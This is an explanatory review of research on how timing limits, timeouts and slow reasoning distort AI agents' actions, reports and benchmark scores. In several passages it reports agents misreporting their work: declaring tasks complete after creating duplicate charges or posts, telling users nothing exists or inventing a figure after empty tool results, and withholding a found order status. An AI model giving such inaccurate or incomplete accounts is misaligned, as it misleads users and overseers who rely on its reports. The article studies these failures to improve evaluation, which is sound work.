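Most screen-controlling agents take a screenshot, reason, act, pause for a fixed time and start again. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes two timing errors that this routine produces. A premature observation is a screenshot taken before the screen has finished responding to the last action, for example while a page is still loading. A stale action was valid for the screen in the agent's screenshot but is no longer valid when the agent acts.

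A fixed pause after each action will be too short for some screens or too long for others. In the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the pause ranges from 0 to 10 seconds. In Su and colleagues' runs, half of the screens settled within 1.22 seconds of an action, but the slowest 1% took more than 15.8 seconds. A two-second pause would waste time after more than half of the actions and still be too short for the slowest screens. During a long pause, the agent can also miss a message that appears only briefly.

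In a test on 100 OSWorld tasks, an unmodified agent using the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash relied on a premature screenshot in 9.6% of steps, and in 17.4% the screen changed between the screenshot and the action. Overall, the agent wasted 16.3% of its running time, which would be about 109 seconds of an average 666-second run. The wasted time consists of waiting for screens that were already ready and steps that had no effect because of bad timing, so slow reasoning accounts for only part of it.

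The 17.4% also overstates the danger, because it counts any significant change anywhere on the screen. When Su and colleagues counted only changes around the spot where the agent was about to act, the share fell to 1.2% of such actions. Changes elsewhere could still matter, though, such as a new error message in a corner.

#### A second model that watches the screen

Su and colleagues' remedy, NightWatch, is a small second model that watches the screen while the main model reasons. The harness uses its judgments in three ways:

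- It cancels the reasoning if a dialog, an error or a different page appears.
- It discards an action if its target has gone or changed.
- It ends the pause as soon as the screen has settled.

In one whack-a-mole game, the agent saw a mole in the center hole 4.9 seconds into the task. Its click was ready at 9.7 seconds, but the mole had moved by then. The harness discarded the click, and the agent hit the mole on its next attempt. Without the watcher, the agent failed this task in all three runs.

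Across the 100 OSWorld tasks, the watcher cut the wasted share from 16.3% to 7.7% and the total time by 8%. The success rate barely changed, at 68.0% compared with 66.3%. On 49 web tasks whose pages change on their own, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%. That gain is about the size of the normal variation between runs, so the evidence that the watcher saves time is stronger than the evidence that it helps agents succeed.

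A watcher like NightWatch can't help an agent if the screen changes before the agent finishes reasoning. In 21 of the 49 web tasks, the agent failed every run with or without NightWatch. On these tasks it spent an average of 9.1 seconds per step generating text, and the notifications and game positions it needed often changed sooner than that. Each restart produced another answer that was already out of date.

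### Waiting too long or acting too soon

If long reasoning causes missed interactions, capping it may be a simple solution. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Frogger, a video game in which the player moves a frog across lanes of traffic. In the paper's version, the cars move each time the model has generated a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen a move. At 50 tokens a second, an interval of 400 tokens would last eight seconds and one of 50 tokens would last one second.

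They sorted failures into two kinds. In a real-time error, the agent fails by doing nothing, as when a car hits the frog while the model is still reasoning. In a logic error, the agent makes a bad move, such as stepping in front of a car it could see coming.

They trained several versions of the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and three matter here. The uncapped version learned in a game that paused while it reasoned. The capped version had to produce a move before the cars next advanced. The third version, described below, learned in a running game and could choose how long to reason. All three then had to cross the road and return to the starting square, a task they had not practiced. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in each way.

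| Interval | Version | Won (%) | Real-time error (%) | Logic error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | Uncapped | 49.2 | 50.8 | 0.0 |
| 400 tokens | Capped | 97.2 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| 400 tokens | Trained in real time | 94.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 200 tokens | Uncapped | 8.0 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| 200 tokens | Capped | 27.8 | 0.0 | 72.2 |
| 200 tokens | Trained in real time | 91.8 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| 100 tokens | Uncapped | 0.3 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
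| 100 tokens | Capped | 27.3 | 0.0 | 72.7 |
| 100 tokens | Trained in real time | 88.3 | 11.6 | 0.1 |
| 50 tokens | Uncapped | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 tokens | Capped | 24.2 | 0.0 | 75.8 |
| 50 tokens | Trained in real time | 69.3 | 19.0 | 11.7 |

The uncapped agent never lost a game through a bad move, but at the shortest interval it lost every game while it was still reasoning. An evaluator who checked only its moves might call its judgment flawless. The absence of logic errors at that interval is almost no evidence of how well the agent would have played with more time. At 400 tokens, the absence of logic errors is more informative because the agent also won about half of its games.

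The cap removed real-time errors by design, since it forced the agent to move in time. With 400 tokens per interval, the capped agent could reason enough and had the best record of the three agents. When the interval fell to 200 tokens, its logic errors rose from 2.8% to 72.2%, because it had to choose before it had worked out a safe move. A developer who sees timeouts disappear after imposing a cap should check whether wrong actions have replaced them.

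#### Learning when to stop reasoning

The third version's training differed in three ways:

- The model practiced in a game that kept running while it reasoned.
- New positions of the cars entered its context during the reasoning, so it could change its mind before moving.
- Training began with a generous interval of 1,600 tokens and shortened it gradually.

Schneider and colleagues added these changes one at a time in a second game, Snake, and measured the reward on a scale from 0 to 1. On familiar types of task with an interval of 200 tokens, practice in a running game raised the reward from 0.16 to 0.56, and fresh observations raised it to 0.94. At 50 tokens, the model had less time to use fresh observations, and they added only 0.05, while the gradual schedule raised the reward from 0.60 to 0.85.

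The trained agent still missed interactions at the shortest interval, where it lost 19% of its Frogger games by inaction, but it won 69.3%, compared with 24.2% for the capped agent. It won more games by reasoning longer in some situations than in others, which a fixed cap can't make an agent do.

### From simulated deadlines to deployed agents

In a simulation, researchers can repeat a task and change only its timing, so they can test whether slowness causes failures. But simulation designers choose tasks in which timing matters, so the results don't show how often deployed agents miss something. In OSWorld, a benchmark closer to ordinary office work, the target of an action rarely changed before the agent acted. But OSWorld is largely static, so it probably underestimates the problem for an agent that watches a live dashboard or handles a group chat.

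Simulated clocks also leave out some real delays. Gaia2's default mode excludes time lost to repeated server errors. When the Meta researchers ran the Time scenarios in real time through commercial providers, scores were lower, largely because the providers limited the rate of requests. According to *ARE*, they left these results out because others could not have reproduced them. The Frogger experiments count only tokens, so a queue at the provider or a slow web search would not add to the agent's measured time. Such delays may make deployed agents later than the simulations suggest. But a faster model or server could meet deadlines that these agents missed. Also, one small model's results in two simple games may not carry over to larger models.

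A simulation also has a program that checks whether each action happened when it was due. Deployed agents seldom have one, so a security analyst reading an agent's report may see no sign that the agent missed an interaction.

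## How does a timeout turn into a false finding in an agent's report?

Unlike many missed interactions, a tool call that times out produces an error. But an analyst usually learns of the error only through the agent's report, after the agent has interpreted it, often with little evidence.

### What the agent learns about a timeout

A tool failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation history, as *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) explains. If that text is "command timed out after 120 seconds", it shows how long the harness waited but not what the command was doing.

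Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RECEIPT* that a software build and a program waiting for the user to confirm something can both end in a timeout. The build may only need more time, but the program will wait forever because nobody is there to answer. The agent also needs to know whether the command is still running, which depends on the harness. Yang and colleagues tested how eight harnesses launch commands on Linux and what each does when a command runs too long.

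| Harness | What it does with a long command |
|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Returns to the agent after 10 s |
| mini-SWE-agent | Kills the command after 30 s |
| Claude Code | Moves the command to the background after 120 s |
| OpenCode | Terminates the command after 120 s |
| Gemini CLI | Terminates the command after 300 s of inactivity |
| Goose, Aider, Terminus 2 | Set no limit |

With these settings, Aider would let a three-minute build finish, Claude Code would keep it running in the background, and mini-SWE-agent would kill it. Someone comparing the three could easily mistake these different outcomes for a difference in ability.

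Sometimes the agent gets no notice that a program was cut short. In Claude Code, an agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent. When a sub-agent started a test program in background mode, the program ended as soon as the sub-agent finished. A main agent that later read the incomplete log might conclude that the program had crashed.

Yang and colleagues also examined the session logs of six developers. The harness ended 81 of 52,953 shell calls at a time limit, which is about one in 650 calls but roughly three for every four sessions. In 27 of the 81, the agent had written a loop that waited for something else, such as a build or an automated test pipeline. A timeout while waiting for a test pipeline shows that the pipeline hadn't finished, but it isn't evidence that the tests would fail.

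### When no answer becomes "nothing there"

Suppose a database query times out, and the surrounding software catches the error and returns an empty list. The agent receives the same input as if the query had run and matched nothing, so it can't tell from that input that the query never finished.

*SilentProbe* (2026) comes closest to measuring what agents do after a timeout, although it studied empty results. In its tests, agents filtered a query by a category name that the service didn't recognize, and the service returned zero rows instead of an error. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended on a response with zero rows. In 41% of cases, the silent failure led the agent to tell the user that nothing existed, and in 28% it did so without any hedge. In another 12% it invented a figure. One model answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies" after the tool returned nothing.

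Most answers included some hedge, so the study doesn't support the claim that agents blindly report false negatives. But only 11 of the 94 agents tried a different value before answering, and none of those attempts recovered a result, because the agents were guessing at names they had never seen. An agent facing a hidden timeout might do better by accident, since repeating the query could work.

An explicit error message probably helps a lot. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which an error flag stopped agents from making up results when an API failed. It adds that a search tool can't raise such a flag, because it can't detect that it has failed to find something. A timeout is easier to handle because the harness detects when the limit expires and only has to report it to the agent.

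Evidence for the complete path from a failed tool to a confident false report is still limited. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 scientific tools that agents can call, confirmed five cases in which the agent misinterpreted a result and four that involved poor error handling or a false claim of success. According to the audit, these cases are illustrations and can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. Neither the audit nor *SilentProbe* counted how often agents report a "timed out" message as "the site is offline".

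*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents abstain from acting when they should, sets a reasonable standard for such cases. If a necessary tool keeps failing, the agent should report the failure and say it can't complete the task, or label any output it couldn't verify. An agent fails if it works around the problem and presents the result as complete. By this standard, an agent whose request timed out should write "the request timed out after 30 seconds, so I could not check the site" rather than "the site is offline".

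### Jobs that the agent kills or forgets

Sometimes an agent gives up on slow work before any time limit expires. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 research tasks on language models, many of which involved training a model for hours. The agent could start a job, get an identifier for it and check on it later.

In one run, training needed about 10 hours and the agent had about 21 hours left. It could have waited, but it reasoned that training was "progressing very slow" and that its time was limited, so it killed the job and looked for a simpler approach. Wu and colleagues call this impatience. An analyst reading the log may infer that the agent tried a method and rejected it, when the agent never found out whether the method worked.

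In another run, an agent started a model server on one of a machine's graphics processors. Fifty-five steps later, apparently unaware that the server was still running, it started a training job that needed all the processors. The job failed with an out-of-memory error. Someone who saw only the error could conclude that the model was too large for the hardware.

Wu and colleagues chose these single cases to illustrate recurring weaknesses, and they give no rates. But they do connect poor waiting to scores. On tasks that required designing a training objective or a reward, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13.0 and 11.6 out of 100, while GPT-5 scored almost exactly zero on both. According to the logs, GPT-5 went into a rapid loop once training began, which ended its runs early, whereas Claude stayed idle until training finished. GPT-5's zeros are therefore weak evidence of how well it can design a training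 objective.

In some tasks, the agents had to write a program that queries a language model and records its answers, and these programs also had to handle timeouts. GPT-5's programs tried up to three times after a timeout before recording a fallback answer. GPT-5 scored 60.1 on these tasks, compared with 36.6 for Claude and 3.3 for the other two models. Wu and colleagues also credit two other features of the programs, so the retries explain only part of the gap. If a program records a fallback answer without retrying, its results don't show that a timeout occurred. The fallback looks like an ordinary answer, though it is probably wrong and only occasionally right by luck.

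### Two actions in the world, one in the report

If the timed-out call was meant to change something, such as by charging a card or publishing a post, the agent may repeat an action that had already succeeded. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* measured this with simulated services and nine models available in September 2026. In 25,930 episodes, it compared the agent's actions and reports against a hidden ledger of what had happened.

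When the service had completed the action and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models checked for the result, found it and moved on. They created duplicates in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the same models created duplicates in 56% of episodes. They usually checked in this case too, but before the request had taken effect.

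Waiting before checking often failed too. Suppose an agent tries to publish a post and the call times out after 30 seconds. The service creates the post at 90 seconds, and new posts take 180 seconds to appear in the listing, so this one appears at 270 seconds. The agent has read about the 180-second delay and waits that long after the error. It checks at 210 seconds, finds nothing and posts again. Agents created a duplicate in all 123 episodes in which they waited at least a minute before repeating the action. Nearly all of these agents had counted the delay from the error rather than from when the request took effect, a time they didn't know.

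The paper proves that no amount of checking can solve this in general. An agent that always completes the task when the first request is lost must send a second request at some point. If the first request is instead delayed until after that point, the agent sees the same evidence up to then, so it still sends the second request and the action happens twice. The proof doesn't apply if the agent knows the longest time a request can take, because it can wait that long before checking. It also doesn't apply if the service accepts idempotency keys, which let the service recognize a repeat. When the researcher added keys to every service, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

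Being able to check an action could even lead to more duplicates. The strongest models created duplicates in 28% to 31% of episodes when an action had no key but could be looked up, compared with 13% when they had no way to check the action. In the latter case, they asked a human operator in 87% of episodes. They trusted a listing when one was available, even when it could not yet show the action.

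In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. A reader of those reports would have no reason to look for a second charge or a second post. The simulation triggered the faults deliberately, so these rates describe what agents do after an ambiguous timeout, not how often such timeouts occur in practice.

### A result that the agent found but didn't report

The harness can also stop an agent that already has the answer. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which a user, played by a second model, wanted the status of one order. The agent, Grok 4.6, asked for a PIN it didn't need. The simulated user made one up, and the agent tried to log in with it 18 times, failing each time. During these attempts, the agent looked up the order and received the correct status, "Delivered", but never told the user. The harness stopped the run at 600 seconds.

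The benchmark correctly recorded a timeout. An evaluator who interprets it as "the agent could not find the order" would be wrong, and only the transcript shows why. This is a single trace that the benchmark's developers picked as a demonstration.

Timeouts may also affect reports that the agent finishes. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of an agent with many tools, notes that repeated timeouts use up the budget without adding evidence and can push the agent to write its final answer under time pressure. The answer may then rest on fewer checks than usual. This is the developers' interpretation of their logs, and they did not test it separately.

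### One agent browses and another judges

In some systems, one agent runs out of time and a different agent writes the finding. *TraceScope* (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking suspicious web addresses that divides the work between two agents.

The operator agent opens the address in a real browser inside a disposable sandbox. It acts like an ordinary user who has received the suspicious message, fills in forms with an invented person's details, and does not judge the page. A separate program records a video of the screen, all network traffic and a log of the agent's actions.

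The adjudicator agent searches the recording for evidence of each technique on a checklist, and never visits the page itself. The checklist has 7, 12 or 14 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. One is a form that captures what the user types. A third component turns the results into an incident report that opens with a verdict of "Phishing" or "Safe".

Because the operator records the page and a separate adjudicator judges the recorded evidence, the adjudicator can't affect the page, and an analyst can examine the same evidence again after the site has disappeared. But the adjudicator can only judge what the operator had time to record. In deployment, the operator had a strict limit of 60 seconds per address. A watchdog process monitors the session from outside and kills the browser and everything attached to it if the session exceeds its time or hangs. For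 comparison, Zhang and colleagues assume that a human analyst needs two minutes for a standard review.

The adjudicator costs more to run on difficult pages. Its median cost was $0.04 per address, while the most expensive 1% of addresses cost about $1.53 or more each. Neither the extra work nor a second run can recover a page that the operator never opened, so two matching verdicts on the same recording are not independent confirmation.

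For each technique, the adjudicator must give one of three results: "confirmed", "suspicious" or "not_observed". There is no value for "not reached". The adjudicator also rates its confidence as high, medium or low, but low confidence could have many causes, so a reader can't tell from it that the recording stopped early.

#### How 18 seconds can change the finding

Here is an invented example of what such a cap can do. A page asks for a user name and password after the operator's fourth step, and each step normally takes 14 seconds. On another run, the model reasons for longer in the second step, which takes 32 seconds.

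| Step | Finished at, normal run | Finished at, slow run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 s | 14 s |
| 2 | 28 s | 46 s |
| 3 | 42 s | 60 s |
| 4 (form appears) | 56 s | 74 s, too late |

In the slow run, the session ends after the third step. The adjudicator finds no form in the recording and returns "not_observed", so the final report states that the system observed no credential form. The analyst gets the wrong impression of the page even though every component worked correctly.

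The normal run had only four seconds to spare, so a single slow step could cause a timeout. If each of the four steps has a 10% chance of taking 18 seconds longer than usual, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The agent would then miss the form on roughly one run in three, even though the form is there every time.

Suppose the analyst submits 100 pages. Half are phishing pages of this kind, and half are harmless pages that take the same four steps to examine. The cap cuts short about 17 sessions in each half. The system returns "not_observed" for all 50 harmless pages and for the 17 or so phishing pages whose form it never reached. About a quarter of those 67 results are for phishing pages.

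That average combines two groups. Of the 67 pages, 33 had complete sessions, and all of those are harmless. The other 34 had truncated sessions, and half of them are phishing pages, the same proportion as in the original pile, so the system has given the analyst no information about them. A fourth result, "not reached", would separate the groups.

#### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 708 live addresses, of which 241 were phishing pages and 467 harmless. Precision was 0.94, so about 6% of its phishing verdicts were false alarms. Recall was 0.78, so it missed about 54 of the phishing pages. The best of three earlier systems, which classify a page from a single snapshot, had a recall of 0.25.

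The time limit may have caused some of the misses, but nothing in the paper or its appendices establishes this. Zhang and colleagues mention the 60-second cap when describing deployment costs, but do not state whether it also applied to the 708-address test. They also do not report how many sessions any limit cut short. They attribute the system's worst result, catching 2 of 12 pages in one group, to servers that blocked the agent and misreadings by the model. The test may also have contained fewer slow pages than usual, because they excluded 56 addresses whose snapshots showed only a loading screen.

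A two-week pilot gives stronger evidence about a related error. Security analysts at one organization submitted 111 addresses that they found suspicious. Forty were offline by the time the system tried them. Of the 71 live sites, 18 returned errors or connection timeouts to a standard crawler, a program that loads pages automatically, although people could open them normally. The crawler therefore failed on 58 addresses, and an analyst who marked them all as "offline" would have been wrong about 18 of them, or 31%.

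The published scores imply that 12 of the 18 were phishing pages. TraceScope, with its full browser, caught seven of these, and the three snapshot systems caught none.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the snapshot systems effectively treated the 18 sites as harmless or nonexistent. That fits the 12 missed phishing pages but not the rest of the scores, which imply that all three systems also wrongly flagged all six harmless sites. Zhang and colleagues suggest that partly loaded pages misled the classifiers. The scoring may instead have counted every page that failed to load as a wrong answer, whatever the right answer was, in which case some of the verdicts in the comparison would actually be load failures.

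The pilot was small, and the analysts chose the addresses because they looked suspicious, so the 31% can't be applied to the web in general. The paper also doesn't separate timeouts from other errors among the 18. The pilot still helps in interpreting larger surveys. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of 15.7 million reported phishing addresses, 61.1% of which returned errors or timeouts to standard crawlers, and they argue that many of those sites may have been live.

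### Data reports that leave things out

In data analysis, the agent often has all the evidence from the start, but long reasoning can still keep parts of it out of the report. *TimeSage-EV* (Yao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on recurring tasks based on public statistics, such as monthly job openings or crop stocks. For each new period, the agent received the data so far and earlier official reports, then had to fill in a set of answer fields and write a short report. A run counted as a failure if it reached the harness's limit of 20 steps or 45 minutes without an answer.

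Yao and colleagues identify "reasoning overrun" as a recurring problem, in which a model follows a long line of reasoning until it times out. They group it with cases where the model forgot its instructions, so their figures don't show how common the timeouts were. A run that times out this way at least ends without a report, so the reader knows that something is missing.

Incomplete reports are harder to notice. The agent filled in the answer fields correctly but left required points out of the written report or failed to support them. Yao and colleagues attribute this partly to overly long reasoning, which makes it hard for the model to gather all the points at the end. The time limit did not cut these reports short. The table shows scores out of 100 on the hardest tasks. Accuracy measures the answer fields, coverage measures how many required points the report contained, and quality measures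 only the writing.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 91.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-397B | 62.5 | 48.2 | 84.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4 | 49.0 | 84.8 |
| Devstral 2 | 59.8 | 48.4 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.7 | 41.8 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 37.1 | 63.1 |

Of the three scores, coverage was the lowest and quality the highest for every model. GPT-5.4's reports scored almost 92 for their writing but covered little more than half of what they should have. A reader can't tell from a clear, well-organized report how much the agent left out. Checking each claim against the data doesn't reveal omissions either, because every claim in an incomplete report can be true.

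The gap between what an agent works out and what it reports is clearest on the medium-difficulty tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 93.4 for accuracy on these but only 76.8 for coverage, so much of what its reports left out was information it already had.

These scores are somewhat uncertain because another language model graded coverage and quality. In a check of 300 of GPT-5.4's outputs, the grading model agreed with a human grader on 94.5% of the coverage judgments but only 76% of the quality judgments. Yao and colleagues tested every model in the same harness and acknowledge that the harness may have caused some of the overruns. A good result here did not require long reasoning, since GPT-5.4 had the best overall score and used the fewest tokens, less than a quarter as many as Sonnet 4.6.

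## How far do time limits change benchmark results?

A benchmark gives different agents the same tasks and usually scores them with an automatic test, so a run that ended too soon can receive the same zero as a wrong answer. Developers use these scores to choose between models, and the scores often differ by only a few percentage points, so it matters how many points a limit can add or remove. The cleanest way to measure this is to run the same agent on the same tasks and change only the limit. Anthropic has run such a test, but it varied memory and processing power rather than time.

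### An experiment with memory and processors

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands in a terminal. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of errors in Anthropic's computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's cluster killed any run that exceeded this amount even for a moment, while the leaderboard's provider allowed short overruns.

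Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table shows three of these settings.

| Allowance | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

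Most of the errors disappeared between the first two settings, but the score hardly changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. The extra memory allowed agents to use approaches that the stricter settings ruled out. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any solution code, while a model that programs the mathematics from scratch can pass.

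A time limit could plausibly rule out slow but sound methods in the same way, but this study didn't measure how much that would change scores. Anthropic mentions only that time limits "start playing a role" in certain configurations. It also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the provider's response times vary with traffic, but it did not measure this formally. The six-point difference is evidence that a resource limit can change scores by more than the gap between leading models, but it is not an estimate of the effect of time. The effect of resource limits also depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

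### Terminal-Bench's changing limits

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have revised its limits more than once. Version 2.1, released in May (Terminal-Bench, 2026), corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. Eight of these had resource budgets too small for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Others had broken because software on the internet had changed, or had instructions that contradicted their tests. Most of the retested agents improved, and the largest gain was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Because the maintainers made all the corrections together, we can't tell how much of this gain came from larger budgets, or how much of that came from extra time rather than memory.

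Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task the same eight-hour limit. The maintainers chose it after running the tasks with ample headroom, following Anthropic's method, and they report that frontier models now time out rarely or never. They numbered the new version 4.0 instead of 3.1 because, under their rules, a change to the agent's resources, like a change to the tasks, means that everyone has to run the benchmark again. Scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 are therefore not directly comparable.

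Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time even with an eight-hour limit. Its running times varied widely, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, more than three times the 6.5 billion that Claude Opus 5 used. It also had trouble staying within its cap on output tokens, and the maintainers had not turned on a setting that would have raised the cap to 128,000. A generous time limit therefore doesn't rule out truncated runs, because another limit, such as a token cap, may end them. Terminal-Bench describes these events as occasional, so Sonnet 5's score is somewhat uncertain, but we can't tell how much higher it would have been without them.

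### Timed out and fully correct

An ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a setup to measure its effect, should give more direct evidence about the effect of time limits. The public Harbor Hub page *terminal-bench/extract-moves-from-video* belongs to a job labeled as a timeout ablation. It lists six attempts by GPT-5.4, running in Codex, to extract a list of moves from a video.

| Duration | Ended by timeout | Score |
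|---|---|---|
| 8 min 38 s | No | 1.00 |
| 24 min 3 s | No | 0.00 |
| 27 min 12 s | No | 1.00 |
| 35 min 23 s | Yes | 1.00 |
| 35 min 33 s | Yes | 0.00 |
| 35 min 37 s | Yes | 1.00 |

Two of the three runs that timed out received full marks. The test checks what the agent has left on the machine, so the agent had presumably already written the correct answer and was still verifying it when time ran out. An evaluator who counted every timeout as a failure would report two successes out of six instead of four.

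The page can't show how a longer or shorter limit would change the result, because it covers only one task and all three timeouts came at about the same point. It does show that running time and correctness can be only loosely related. One run succeeded in under nine minutes, and another stopped on its own after 24 minutes with a wrong answer.

### When most failures are timeouts

Timeouts are far more common on longer tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a scientific data pipeline, with a 90-minute limit per task. A grader scores each task from 0 to 1, giving credit for partial progress, and a task counts as solved at 0.95 or above.

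Time ran out while the agent was still working in 79% of the unsolved runs (518 of 660). The agent stopped by itself in another 19%, and the harness failed in the remaining 3%. The paper's other figures imply 732 unsolved runs rather than 660, so this breakdown may come from an earlier version with fewer models.

The timed-out runs had average partial scores of only 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model, so most were nowhere near finished. A few more minutes would probably not have saved most of these agents, though much more time might have. The researchers had also adjusted the difficulty of the tasks by running one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, repeatedly under the same 90-minute limit until the tasks were challenging but solvable in principle. Tasks chosen this way are likely to produce many timeouts.

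The time limit may also have differed between models. Tencent's Hy3 averaged 176 minutes per task, nearly twice the stated maximum, which suggests that its runs were allowed more time.

#### What a one-hour limit would have changed

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) expanded the benchmark to 77 tasks, raised the limit to three hours and graded each run every 30 minutes during the run. The grade after 60 minutes approximates what the same run would have earned under a one-hour limit. Using grades from the same run avoids comparing separate short and long runs, which would differ by chance as well as in length.

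Of all the solutions, 42% came after the first hour and 21% after the second. A one-hour limit would have had almost no effect at the top of the table, since GPT-6 Astra found 34 of its 36 solutions within the first hour. Farther down, it would have moved Tencent's hy4 from fourth to ninth and DeepSeek V4 Pro from eighth to 13th. But these ranks depend on a small number of tasks. Hy4 solved 15 of the 77 tasks within three hours, and GLM-5.3, in the next group down, solved 12.

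The two models that would have lost most were slow for different reasons. Hy4 typically solved a task in 58 steps, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 68, but each step took 141 seconds. The fastest model, MiniMax M3, took 23 seconds per step. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically needed 147 steps. Faster servers alone might therefore raise hy4's one-hour score, but DeepSeek V4 Pro would probably also need to solve tasks in fewer steps.

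A shorter limit can also raise a score. In 65 runs, the final grade was more than 0.05 below the grade at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs involved games or puzzles, where a later move can spoil a good position.

These are estimates, because an agent that expected to be stopped after an hour might have worked differently from the start. Many of the researchers work at Tencent, whose own model gains five places from the longer limit. The share of runs that time out is also less informative in this version than in the first, because the harness sends an agent back to work if it wrongly claims to have finished. An unsolved run will therefore usually last until the limit, whether or not the agent has anything useful left to try.

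#### The same benchmark under other limits

Studies that use the same benchmark can set different limits. *T1* (2026), a paper about training agents for terminal work, reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on the original 46 long tasks. Its agents had one hour and at most 60 turns, and in each turn they issued shell commands and read the result. In the first study by Li and colleagues, agents had 90 minutes for the same 46 tasks and took an average of 239 steps. An agent that needed 100 steps to finish a task could have passed it in that study but not in *T1*, so the scores are not directly comparable.

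If a study reports how often its agents ran out of budget, readers can roughly estimate how much the limit contributed to a gap in scores. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) compared two agent designs, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a limit of 20 turns per question. On questions that required linking four facts, the standard design scored 42.0%. It ran out of turns without answering on 17.8% of the questions and was right on 51.1% of those it answered. The new design, SLEUTH, scored 53.1% and ran out of turns on 11.1%.

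If the standard design had run out of turns as rarely as SLEUTH, with the same accuracy on the questions it answered, it would have scored 0.889 × 51.1, or about 45.4%. So the turn limit accounts for roughly 3 of the 11 points between the two designs. This estimate may be too high, because the questions that use up an agent's turns are probably harder than average, and the agent might have gotten many of them wrong even with more turns.

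### Two hours and a handful of actions

Long reasoning can use up even a generous limit. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 2 to 12 hours to improve something that already worked, such as speeding up a program or training a better small model. Agents that made no meaningful improvement scored zero. Xu and colleagues inspected all 302 zero-scoring runs by their 11 main models.

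In some of these runs, long reasoning made a single model call hang for more than 25 minutes, about a fifth of a two-hour budget. Some open-weight models used up the full two hours after only a few actions. Kimi K2.6 timed out on all three attempts at one task after 2 to 11 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro took fewer than ten actions in 9 of 12 runs on GPU programming tasks.

DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.00 on those graphics tasks, while the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.24. Over the whole benchmark they were almost level, at 0.38 and 0.37. Like GPT-5's near-zero scores in *InnovatorBench*, the 0.00 is weak evidence about the model's ability, because in most runs V4 Pro barely began to write and test code. It does show that the model delivered nothing useful in the time allowed, which matters to anyone with a similar deadline.

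None of the proprietary models failed this way. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to extremely long chains of reasoning. They reached the models through various providers, so slow servers may also have contributed.

GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 had the opposite problem. They often submitted their work after very little exploration, with much of the time unused, so a longer limit wouldn't have helped them. Xu and colleagues blame this habit for the two models' low ranks, but one of their experiments casts some doubt on that explanation for GPT-5.4. On 25 of the tasks, they used a different harness and instructed agents in the prompt to keep optimizing and not submit early. Two weaker models' average scores rose by 0.13 and 0.20, but GPT-5.4's fell by 0.03. Because the harness changed along with the prompt, the experiment doesn't isolate the prompt's effect.

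### Does more reasoning lower scores?

If long reasoning causes timeouts, raising a model's reasoning effort could lower its score even if each decision improves. A widely noted result seems to fit this idea. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) carried out 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, and they report in their summary that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most cases.

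The detailed result is weaker than the summary. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, and some of those may be ties. A fair coin tossed 36 times has about a one-in-five chance of landing heads at least 21 times. This is only a rough guide because the comparisons share models and tasks, but the result fits the view that extra effort made no consistent difference at least as well as the view that it lowered accuracy.

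Kapoor and colleagues do not attribute this result to timeouts, and their timing data would be poor evidence that timeouts caused it. They ran hundreds of tasks in parallel, and they warn that rate limits may have made the recorded times unrepresentative of normal use. A proper check would compare the share of truncated runs at low and high effort. Their logs are public, so other researchers could attempt this.

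*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher effort often solves more tasks in total but fails some that lower effort solved. It notes that ordinary variation between runs can also cause these failures, even if the extra reasoning never makes success less likely on any task.

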